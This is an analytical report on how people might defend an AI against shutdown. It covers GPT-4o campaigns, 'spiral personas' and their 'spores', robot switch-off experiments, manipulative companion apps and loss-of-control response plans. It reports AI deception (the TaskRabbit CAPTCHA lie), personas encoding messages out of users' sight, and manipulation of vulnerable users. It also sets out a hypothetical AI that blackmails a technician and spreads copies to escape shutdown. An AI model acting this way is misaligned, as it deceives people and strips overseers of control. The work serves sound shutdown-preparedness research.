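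There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model has no wish to survive. If training rewards a model for being liked, some of the people who like it will defend it.

OpenAI may have tried to use the model's influence to persuade users to accept its replacement. According to the press release, the company instructed GPT-4o to describe the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial", which the campaigners regarded as manipulation. The Freemen in Montana surrendered with the approval of a jailed leader, but they had been able to send one of their own men to talk to him. An AI's followers are unlikely to trust its approval of a shutdown if they know that its developer wrote its instructions.

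### Reports of threats to OpenAI's staff

TBPN Digest (2025), an automated summary of a technology talk show, reported in November that angry GPT-4o users were sending threatening messages to OpenAI employees. It attributed the claim to Rune Kvist, who worked for a different company, and added that AI seemed to have written many of the messages. The summary quotes none of the threats, and no police report or OpenAI statement has confirmed them. Some employees probably did receive abuse, as people in online disputes often do, but this is not enough evidence to call the movement violent.

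A more serious threat came from the side opposed to AI development, so it should not be counted as an attack by GPT-4o's defenders. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it believed a former activist from StopAI, a group that opposes AI development, wanted to hurt its staff.

### Spiral personas

GPT-4o was also the source of most of the cases in Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a report on people who spent months promoting a chatbot's messages. Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and noticed that many chatbot characters talked about the same things, above all spirals. She called these characters "spiral personas". They claimed to be awake and encouraged their users to awaken others.

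Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. Lopez thinks an update on 27 March was a more likely cause than the flattering update that many people blamed and OpenAI later withdrew. The flattering update came out at the end of April, after the increase had begun. The coalition campaigning for open weights wants the version from March.

#### How they formed and what they asked for

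A typical case began when a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened". Some users had started the conversation with a "seed", text that other people shared to produce this effect. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that about half worked. Heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible, while sexual or romantic role-play did not. These impressions come from public accounts, with no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users.

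The user would then introduce the persona on Reddit, often with a long manifesto written by the AI, and stop posting about old interests. Next, the pair usually started a project, such as writing new seeds, setting up a forum or campaigning for AI rights. Some published texts in the hope that companies would use them to train future models.

Many users also made "spores", files that described a persona in enough detail for it to reappear in a new conversation or on another company's AI. The chatbot often suggested this. Because a spore does not contain the model weights, it would not help anyone restart a model that the authorities had shut down, but it could let a user feel that the same character had survived.

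By the summer some users were posting almost nothing of their own. They copied messages back and forth so that two personas could talk, and in one case the personas switched to an encoding that their users probably could not read. An AI with a dangerous plan could use such people, because they were already delivering messages without knowing their contents. The decoded messages that Lopez published included commitments to non-violence, and she found the personas' occasional plans to replace civilisation very silly.

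Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands, including communities on other websites and people who never posted. One reader suggested the total could exceed a million if affected people were as reluctant to post as everyone else. Lopez's lower range is more plausible if the personas got people who rarely posted to post more, and she thought perhaps 30% of the accounts were new. Nobody has counted the cases systematically.

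#### Parasites or misguided altruism?

Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic because they spread through their users and reinforced those users' false beliefs. A commenter on the report, nostalgebraist, objected that this leaves out what the users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and needs help has a good reason to post strange messages for it. On this view the users were mistaken altruists, and describing them as hosts is like explaining Christianity without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

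Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many of them, but said good motives do not make a relationship harmless, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might be happy to spread it. She also thought the personas made people feel specially chosen, which gave them a less altruistic reason to help. Another commenter suspected that the chatbots had mostly strengthened a sense of importance people already had.

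The disagreement matters because it affects what might change people's minds. Evidence that the persona was not conscious should influence an altruist who trusted its source. It would have less effect on someone whose main reward was being important. That person might need another way to feel valued.

Lopez warned that the personas might be harmful, but she also took seriously the possibility that they were conscious, and thought even a small chance of personhood deserved some consideration. She began saving encrypted copies of the spores she found and invited users to send her more. This was lawful, and a spore is much less dangerous than a set of weights, but it shows that someone can recognise the risks of an AI and still help preserve part of it.

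Raymond Douglas, who has also written about these cases, thinks that the parasite is the replicating pattern rather than the persona. A persona exists in particular conversations, while the pattern of text and behaviour spreads from person to person, and the versions that people copy most will become the most common. A persona could be friendly even if the pattern that produced it did harm. If Douglas is right, persuading one user to give up one persona would not stop the pattern from spreading to other people.

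However, the seeds may not carry much information. Another reader compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way those proteins already could. Some users were upset to find strangers posting insights they thought were their own, which suggests that similar personas were appearing independently. If so, the model matters more than the text, and removing or retraining the model should prevent many new cases.

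### How people stopped believing

According to Lopez, people most often abandoned a persona because it told a lie too obvious to ignore. Some members of religious movements left for a similar reason, when a leader broke the movement's own rules. Lopez's finding also supports Weber's idea that followers need continuing proof of a leader's gifts.

The number of active users then seemed to fall noticeably in August 2025, probably because GPT-4o was removed, Lopez thinks. Some people mourned the model as they would a friend or lover. Others gradually went back to writing their own posts about their previous interests.

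GPT-4o returned within days, but only for paying subscribers. Anyone who had used it for free lost it permanently, so its removal could still have had this effect. News reports about chatbot delusions could also have made people more sceptical that summer. Lopez did not publish monthly figures, and some of those who stopped posting may have continued in private. The timing is therefore only suggestive evidence that removing a model can break an attachment.

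Sometimes a second opinion was enough to change a user's mind. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether he was deluded, and it reassured him that he wasn't. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be real.

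Consulting a second AI does not always help. In a comment on Lopez's report, one man said he fed a persona's text to several companies' models, including Gemini, and got the same persona from all of them. The difference may be that Brooks asked Gemini to assess a claim, while this man gave it a character to play. He wrote that he hardly needed food or sleep during his altered state, which lasted from April to about late June. He later used the phrase "The moon is cheese" to remind himself that the chatbot would agree with anything. When other readers told him that his symptoms sounded like mania, he agreed that many did.

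Brooks later helped to run the Human Line Project, a support group that another Canadian, Etienne Brisson, started in 2025 after a relative was hospitalised with a chatbot delusion. Members talk to people who have had the same experience and are less likely to ridicule them. Barker played a similar role for doubting members of the Unification Church. No controlled study has tested whether such groups speed up recovery, and people who join one have usually already begun to doubt the chatbot.

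The group also helped researchers study private conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. These claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

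The claims might have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed might have prompted the claims. Either way, the chat logs are better evidence than Reddit posts of how the beliefs developed, because the users were not writing for an audience. The logs are less useful for explaining recovery, because all 19 people had come to see the experience as harmful and were not compared with people who still believed.

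### Would anyone have broken the law?

No one is known to have stolen a model to save it. Most of GPT-4o's defenders had no opportunity, because subscribers can't access the weights. They also had legal alternatives. They could pay for the API, and some built imitations of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The organisers of *Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition for the weights, promised guides to recreating GPT-4o with other companies' models. Anyone satisfied with one of these alternatives would have no reason to steal the weights.

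Public posts are a poor guide to what the same people would do without those alternatives. Some people exaggerate for effect, as Lai points out, and a user who promises to fight for an AI forever may forget about it in a month. Anyone seriously planning a theft would probably not post about it. The number of posts also overstates the number of people, because the posts in Lai's study include some from automated accounts and the accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average. Finally, the dispute was over a product that its owner had chosen to discontinue, so nobody had to decide whether to obey an emergency order against an AI that was putting lives at risk.

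OpenAI's employees had a much better opportunity than its customers, but those who spoke publicly mostly opposed the campaign. A colleague who sympathised with it would have had good reason to keep quiet after seeing the jokes about a funeral. Lai and Wu could not detect such a person by searching for a hashtag, and an employer might not notice them either.

One of the legal alternatives, running a GPT-4o companion through the API, will end on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI removes the model, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). These users will then have to accept an imitation, give up the companion or find someone with a copy of the model.

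## Experiments and surveys on sparing, trusting and obeying an AI

Psychologists have given people something close to a choice between sparing a machine and obeying a direct order to switch it off, which GPT-4o's defenders never faced. These experiments used small robots rather than powerful AI systems. Other researchers have measured how attached people become to chatbots and how far chatbots can change their opinions.

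### Robots that asked to stay on

In the best-known experiment, people spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then had the chance to switch it off (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018, *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*). The researchers told 85 participants, nearly all students at a German university, that they were helping to improve the robot's conversation. The participants planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. In fact, an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies.

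The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot stayed silent for about half of them, but for the others it cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would never get light again.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. With so few participants, the true share who would spare a pleading robot could be between about 19% and 45%, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

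The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Pity resembles the motive of someone attached to an AI, while respect for the robot's wishes is closer to an objection on principle.

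Half of the participants had met a friendly version of Nao that joked about eating a pizza as big as itself. The rest had met a businesslike version that just recorded their answers. Friendliness made no clear difference to how many people left the robot on, although those who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards. People hesitated longest when the businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, taking 14 seconds on average, compared with six seconds for the friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed. The plea therefore affected people more than the robot's friendliness did, but they had spent only ten minutes with it, which is too short to test the effect of a friendship.

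#### When someone gives an order

Nobody had told Horstmann's participants to switch the robot off. In earlier experiments, people told to harm a robot or switch it off nearly always obeyed. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck had a talking, cat-like robot beg for its life while a scientist watched. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, every participant switched it off, though they believed this would erase its memory and personality. They hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been clever and agreeable during a game beforehand.

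Bartneck and other colleagues also repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. When the learner was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum, although they felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable. In the comparable experiment with a human learner, 40% had done so.

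In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a Nao robot after a short task. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students held back, either because they did not want to switch it off or did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, then assured them that switching it off would not harm the robot. According to the researchers' description of the procedure, everyone eventually switched it off.

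Calm reassurance from the person in charge seems to have been enough. But it was easy to believe, because the robot would be unharmed and anyone could switch it back on. An official about to delete an AI could not honestly give the same reassurance.

The experiment also had no group with a silent robot, so some of the 35 may have hesitated for other reasons. They were speaking English, a foreign language, to a kind of machine they had never used. Students who felt tense or uncomfortable were more likely to hold back, which suggests that some were confused rather than loyal. Students who had supervised the robot were about as likely to hold back as those who had worked with it as equals, but the supervisors who switched it off did so more quickly.

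A robot's shutdown can feel like a death even if the robot asks for nothing. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm that moved as if it were watching them, and then switch it off. When all its motors cut out at once, most of the students described it as dying. When the arm slowly folded itself up first, most said it had gone to sleep, and they found it more likeable and intelligent. So the way a shutdown looks can affect how people feel about it, even if they have no real relationship with the machine.

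Nobody seems to have repeated the pleading experiment with a current chatbot. Nao had one prepared plea and could not argue. A current AI could ask about a person's doubts and answer each one, so it might persuade more people to spare it. But people now talk to machines every day, and the novelty that made some of the students pause has probably worn off.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

A longer relationship should be a better test of attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or to talk with one of two kinds of chatbot voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

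Participants rated their emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5, including how much they needed it and how distressed they felt without it. After the first week the average was only 1.45. By the end, heavier users were more dependent and lonelier, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

That does not prove the chatbot caused these problems. People chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so those who were becoming lonely may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

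Random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of how people used the chatbot. For the same amount of time spent using it, people assigned to type became more dependent than people assigned to speak. Those assigned to discuss personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. People can apparently come to need a chatbot without confiding in it, so an AI that people used all day for work might gain defenders even if they didn't see it as a friend.

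The trial provides little evidence about the most devoted users. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, and most had never used a companion app. Those who had used one before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT, which could mean that attachment carries over from one AI to another or that some people become attached more easily.

### What happens when users say goodbye

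Companion apps earn more when people keep talking, and some try to stop users from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps. Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37% of their replies, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users into staying.

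The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six answers. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's answer to "goodbye" | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 0.2 | 16 |
| Said it had one more thing to tell them | 3.6 | 98 |
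| Pretended to grab their arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complained that they had not answered it | 1.5 | 55 |
| Complained that they were leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 |
| Said it existed only for them and needed them | 0.9 | 42 |

Every manipulative answer kept people longer than the polite one, but the desperate plea was the least effective of them. Curiosity explained why hinting at one more thing worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups, as people told the chatbot off. Guilt explained none of the effect. Of a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

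Pleading had little effect here, although 13 of 43 people left Nao on after it pleaded with them. One possible reason is that closing a chat does the chatbot no obvious harm, whereas Nao's participants were deciding whether to switch off a robot that said it was frightened. Nao also had a body. The people in this experiment had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually requires a closer relationship. Someone who had talked to a companion every night for a year might react very differently to the same plea.

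In a final experiment, needy and coercive messages made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. An AI that begged its users for help could therefore drive some of them away. It might do better by making them curious, for example by promising to reveal something important if they kept it running another day.

### Changing opinions and asking for favours

An AI that wants to stay on may try to convince people that shutting it down is a mistake. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots can change opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on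 average.

Conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved the average rating by almost 12 points, compared with no such conversation. This appears to be the version that Adele Lopez linked to spiral personas. In a direct comparison, it was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers considered the two versions equal in scale, so the newer one was probably more persuasive because of the extra training OpenAI gave it.

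Models were more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This evidence suggests that an AI could win people over without knowing their secrets, by making many plausible claims, some of them false, faster than anyone could check them.

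About 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. An AI that could talk to its supporters every day would not have to rely on one conversation, but the authorities could expect some of its influence to fade after they cut it off.

Human negotiators may struggle to argue against such a system, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests. However, the FBI's negotiators in Montana did not win by arguing better than the Freemen's leaders, and relatives and trusted go-betweens would still be of some use against an AI skilled in debate.

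Moving a slider on a questionnaire takes no effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also by Hackenburg and three colleagues, suggests that the influence extends to behaviour. But most political acts are legal and fairly easy, unlike hiding a server to keep an AI from being shut down.

#### Doing what a machine asks

People will also follow a machine's instructions, at least when little is at stake. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants searched for things on a screen, and when they asked to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. They continued for up to 11 minutes when the coach was a robot, but complied more with a human coach. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Őrsi and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which a robot was more persuasive as an equal than as a superior with the power to punish.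 An AI might therefore get more help by asking than by giving orders.

People seem to find it harder to hand moral judgements over to an AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes comments from people who saw an AI's answers to moral problems. They praised its logic, but some called its decisions ruthless or thought it lacked empathy. They did not treat it as the final authority. A person who doubts an order from an AI might be relieved to hear that others have the same doubts.

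The best-known case of an AI asking a stranger for help is from 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model, testers had the model contact a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

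That worker was deceived, and one person doing one small job is almost no evidence of how many others would have agreed. But the case does show why an AI may not need loyalty to get simple errands done. There seem to be no trials of the harder request, in which people know that their employer is an AI and that the task could get them into trouble.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots may be able to lead people out of false beliefs as well as into them. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence in a short conversation. A comparison group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

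Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Belief fell even among people who considered it important to them. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of 128 claims made by the AI as true. The drop in belief was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would do little to change them.

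The effect lasted better than the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, perhaps because people find it hard to forget a good answer to their own best argument. Allan Brooks also changed his mind when Gemini assessed his specific claim.

Some defenders of an AI would hold beliefs of this kind. They might think the company had invented the danger to save money, or that officials had faked the evidence of an attack. Answering those claims one by one seems worth trying, because it is much closer to what Costello and colleagues tested than a general statement that the AI was unsafe would be.

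Even after a 20% reduction, someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at 64 and still think the theory was probably true. The participants had also agreed to talk to the AI, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. A person who had hidden a copy of a model would have to admit to a crime as well as a mistake. Like Charles Laughead after the failed flood prophecy, that person might feel unable to doubt.

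Defenders of one AI might also refuse to trust another company's chatbot, which they could easily see as speaking for the enemy. In the trial, a single AI presented mostly accurate evidence and nobody argued for the other side, whereas an AI facing shutdown could spend hours each day explaining the evidence away to its defenders. Corrections would probably work better once the defenders could no longer talk to it.

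Factual corrections would be least effective with people whose loyalty does not depend on a factual mistake. A user who misses an AI companion may accept everything the authorities say about it and still want it back.

### What the public thinks

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed US adults repeatedly about AI since 2021. In 2023, about one in five thought some existing AI was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings. Most of the survey's moral questions concern a hypothetical sentient AI. That year, 71% agreed that such an AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it.

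In the same survey, 71% wanted to treat sentient AI with respect and 69% supported a ban on it, so at least 40% must have held both views. These views are consistent, since someone can want sentient AI not to exist and still object to cruelty towards it. But support for AI rights is therefore a poor measure of how many people would oppose a shutdown. Some of those who wanted legal rights for AI might accept a shutdown if a judge had approved it.

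*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the institute's nationally representative sample from 2024 with volunteers from Prolific, a website researchers use to find participants. The volunteers were better educated and had more experience with AI, but expressed less moral concern for it. Experiments that recruit through such websites may therefore underestimate how many people would want to spare an AI.

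Among Americans, concern about AI is much more common than enthusiasm. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the earlier share. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 17% a positive one. Nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate it. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and reached the conclusion in its article's title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

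An order to shut down a dangerous AI would probably have considerable public support at first. But people can dislike AI in general and still be fond of the one they use, much as American voters tend to disapprove of Congress but re-elect their own representative. Young adults may be an example. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of those under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. Yet young adults are also more likely than average to use chatbots for emotional support. The critics and the chatbot users may be different people, or the same people may worry about jobs and still want to keep their chatbot.

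None of these questions was about switching off an AI that the respondent relied on. A useful survey would describe a specific system and the harm it had done, then ask respondents what they would do if the government ordered its shutdown. It would also need to protect respondents who were thinking of breaking the law. Indirect questions, like those researchers used to measure support for the Taliban in Afghan villages, might get more honest answers.

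### Hesitating, objecting and defying

A person can hesitate to switch off a machine without thinking it wrong to do so, or think it wrong but be unwilling to disobey an order to do it. Bartneck's participants hesitated and then obeyed. Many people who told the Sentience Institute that they supported AI rights have presumably never protested for them. The three reactions also have different causes. Hesitation may last a few seconds and come from surprise, an opinion depends partly on the wording of the question, and defiance depends on the penalty, the opportunity and who is watching.

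People overestimate how readily they would defy authority. Milgram described his obedience experiment to 110 people and asked when they would stop giving shocks, and all of them said they would stop before the end. In the best-known version of the actual experiment, 65% continued to the strongest shock. Someone who promises in a survey to defend an AI from the government may well give in when an official arrives with a court order.

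But obedience depends on the official being present. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reported that only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone. Some gave weaker shocks than ordered and assured the experimenter that they were following the procedure. A technician told to shut down an AI could similarly leave some machines on and record them as off. Milgram's participants were trying to protect a person, though, and fewer people might risk deceiving an official to protect a machine.

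This difference could affect how well a shutdown works. In most of the robot experiments, the participant was close to an experimenter for less than an hour, but a data-centre technician may work alone all night and may have known the AI for years. On the other hand, the technician could lose a job or go to prison, whereas a student who spared Nao risked nothing. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether real defiance would be more or less common than in the laboratory.

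People can also help an AI without meaning to defy anyone, and a survey about loyalty would miss them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, describes exercises in which models got around human overseers partly because the overseers became inattentive and trusting.

### How few defenders would be enough

The number of defenders an AI needs depends on their goal. If they want to change what most people regard as normal, they may need to be a large minority. In a 2018 experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues, online groups first agreed on a name for a person in a picture, and then planted participants insisted on a different one. The new name usually took over once they made up about a quarter of the group.

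A much smaller share of the population can force a government to give way if those people are active. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied mass movements against governments and found that almost none failed once 3.5% of the population took part at the peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, far more than have ever campaigned for an AI. The figure describes past movements, most of which also had many sympathisers who stayed at home, so it doesn't guarantee success.

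One person could be enough to keep a copy of an AI. *The Law of Stop* points out that the ability to halt a system depends partly on who controls the permissions of the program that runs it. An administrator with those permissions, or with access to the weights, matters more than a million petition signers.

Suppose that n people each have enough access to save a copy, and that each has the same small probability q of trying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tries is

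1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows some results.

| People with access | If 1 in 1,000 would try | If 1 in 100 would try | If 3 in 100 would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |

Experiments of the usual size can't distinguish between these columns. Even if all 106 of the students whom Őrsi and colleagues studied did switch the robot off in the end, the true rate of refusal among similar people could still be almost 3%. That would be excellent compliance for most purposes, but at that rate, at least one of 200 people with access to a model's weights would almost certainly try to save the AI.

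The calculation may exaggerate the danger because an attempt could fail. Someone who copied the weights would still need powerful computers and would have to avoid detection. The people with access would also not be independent if the same AI had befriended all of them, since their loyalties would tend to rise and fall together. For a given average loyalty, this makes it less likely that at least one person will try, but more likely that several will try at once.

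Engineers may also differ from the public. They know how the models work, which could make them less likely to see one as a friend, and the Prolific volunteers with more AI experience did express less moral concern. But Blake Lemoine was an engineer too, and people who spend years building a system have reasons to care about it that students who meet a robot for ten minutes do not. The relevant figure is the share of people with access who would act, and no published survey seems to have measured it.

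## What the record implies for an order to shut down an AI

Officials ordering a shutdown would probably have to guess how many people would try to obstruct it. They could still prepare for the different kinds of defender and decide in advance what to offer each.

### Existing plans

Governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. In September 2025, for example, China issued a guide to handling security emergencies at generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Researchers have also published plans for AI systems that escape human control, but several include little about people who might want such a system to keep running.

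In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes stopping an escaped AI by cutting off the data centres, networks, power, production and robots it needs. In the mildest cases, officials would isolate a single data centre. In the worst, they would shut down power and production widely and accept catastrophic harm to prevent human disempowerment. They would take each step only when the AI is doing roughly as much damage as the step would cause.

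The plan treats accidents differently from attacks. Automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, would deal with AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise. An AI that deliberately resists would face increasingly severe measures, and officials would keep each one in place until they were sure it had worked. Gruetzemacher also counts it as an accidental loss of control if a society depends on AI too heavily to agree to switch it off. This is the closest the plan comes to considering public opposition to a shutdown.

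After containing the AI, officials would have to remove every remaining copy before turning anything back on. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once the authorities relax. A human defender could do the same by keeping a copy on a hard drive and restarting it later. The plan's main safeguard against persuasion is tighter regulation of dangerous technologies such as bioengineering, which would limit what a persuaded person could do. None of its measures deals with people who support the AI willingly.

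Better technical security could make such people more important. Gruetzemacher draws on research by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who argue that good security engineering would force even a superintelligent AI to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. That would be progress, because people are less predictable than software flaws, but the AI's remaining chances of success would then depend on people.

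*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven warning signs that might help officials notice trouble earlier. They include deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation, which can involve manipulating people into helping. Its warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work.

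Someone who volunteers to hide an AI, as many of the spies Herbig studied volunteered their secrets, might not trigger this warning, because the AI would not have manipulated anyone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave detailed responses to later publications and do not propose a way to deal with people who help the AI.

RAND ran its crisis exercise four times in 2025 with different participants. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learn that AI agents nobody controls carried out the attack and are taking over factories. In two of the runs, participants worried that the public might panic and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since vigilantes might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

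RAND's account of the exercise never mentions anyone taking the AI's side. This may be because the AI in the scenario had no known motives and did not communicate with the participants, which gave them no reason to like it. A future exercise could use a popular AI with millions of users, some of whom had already gone to court.

Other proposals would help with particular kinds of defender. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend stronger security for model weights, regular emergency exercises and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. If somebody copies the weights, a colleague may be the first to notice and would need a safe way to report it.

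Barnett and colleagues propose models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful. They rate the technology's readiness as low, meaning it has no working prototype.

### How an AI differs from a human patron

Plans based on human patrons would need adjusting, because an AI has some advantages over a gang leader or a prophet and some serious weaknesses.

| Difference from a human patron | Likely effect |
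|---|---|
| It can talk to millions of people separately | Strengthens loyalty, because each follower can have its full attention |
| People can copy it | Lets a single defender save it |
| It can survive the loss of one site | Gives defenders a reason to hold out after a successful raid |
| Its followers may never meet | Could help either side |
| It runs on computers that other people own | Lets the owners cut it off from most of its followers at once |
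| Those computers may record its conversations | Helps investigators find the people it has asked for help |

An AI that talks to people separately can treat them differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which AI models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving properly with everyone else. For an AI with 20 million users, 2% would be 400,000 people. Most of them would never hide a server to stop a shutdown. Officials who tested the AI by chatting with it might see nothing wrong.

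Followers of the AI who never meet can't see one another leave, so one departure won't set off others in the way Kuran described. But they lack the support of fellow believers, which Festinger and his colleagues thought a belief needed to survive clear disproof. Once the AI goes silent, an isolated follower may have nobody left to explain the evidence away.

Records could be the authorities' biggest advantage. A company that runs an AI may have a record of every favour the AI asked for, much as Montesinos had films of his own bribes. But the company would have no record of conversations with a copy on somebody's private machine, and investigators might struggle to read coded messages like those some spiral personas used.

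The authorities are in a much stronger position while the AI runs only on computers whose owners cooperate, because they can shut it down everywhere and read its past messages. Once a copy gets out, they may have to search among millions of people for the one who has it.

### A hypothetical order

Suppose investigators discover that an AI with 20 million users has been lying to its developer and getting people to rent servers for its copies. The government orders the developer to shut it down. The order affects a man who talks to the AI every evening, a trader who rents servers for it, a technician it is blackmailing, a lawyer who thinks it may have interests of its own, and a manager who believes its servers are simply earning money for the company.

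Officials have five measures that might persuade these people to cooperate.

| Measure | Historical support | When delay is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement service | Attacks in Iraq fell where American commanders paid for small local projects | If the AI keeps running until the replacement is ready |
| Notice and a choice | GPT-4o users who complained about losing their choice of model were more likely to talk about rights, as Lai found | If notice comes before the AI loses its connection |
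| Leniency for handing over copies | Italy's 1991 law appeared to help prosecutors, while Malaya's 1955 amnesty set no deadline and achieved little | If people can wait to see who wins |
| Publication of the AI's own records | A single video started the collapse of Montesinos's network | If running copies can discredit the evidence before it appears |
| Stored weights in place of deletion | The Freemen surrendered when they could tell themselves the fight would continue in court | If a thief reaches the stored copy before officials secure it |

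The evidence for storing the weights is the least direct, because the Freemen's surrender suggests only that people give up more easily when they don't have to concede the whole argument.

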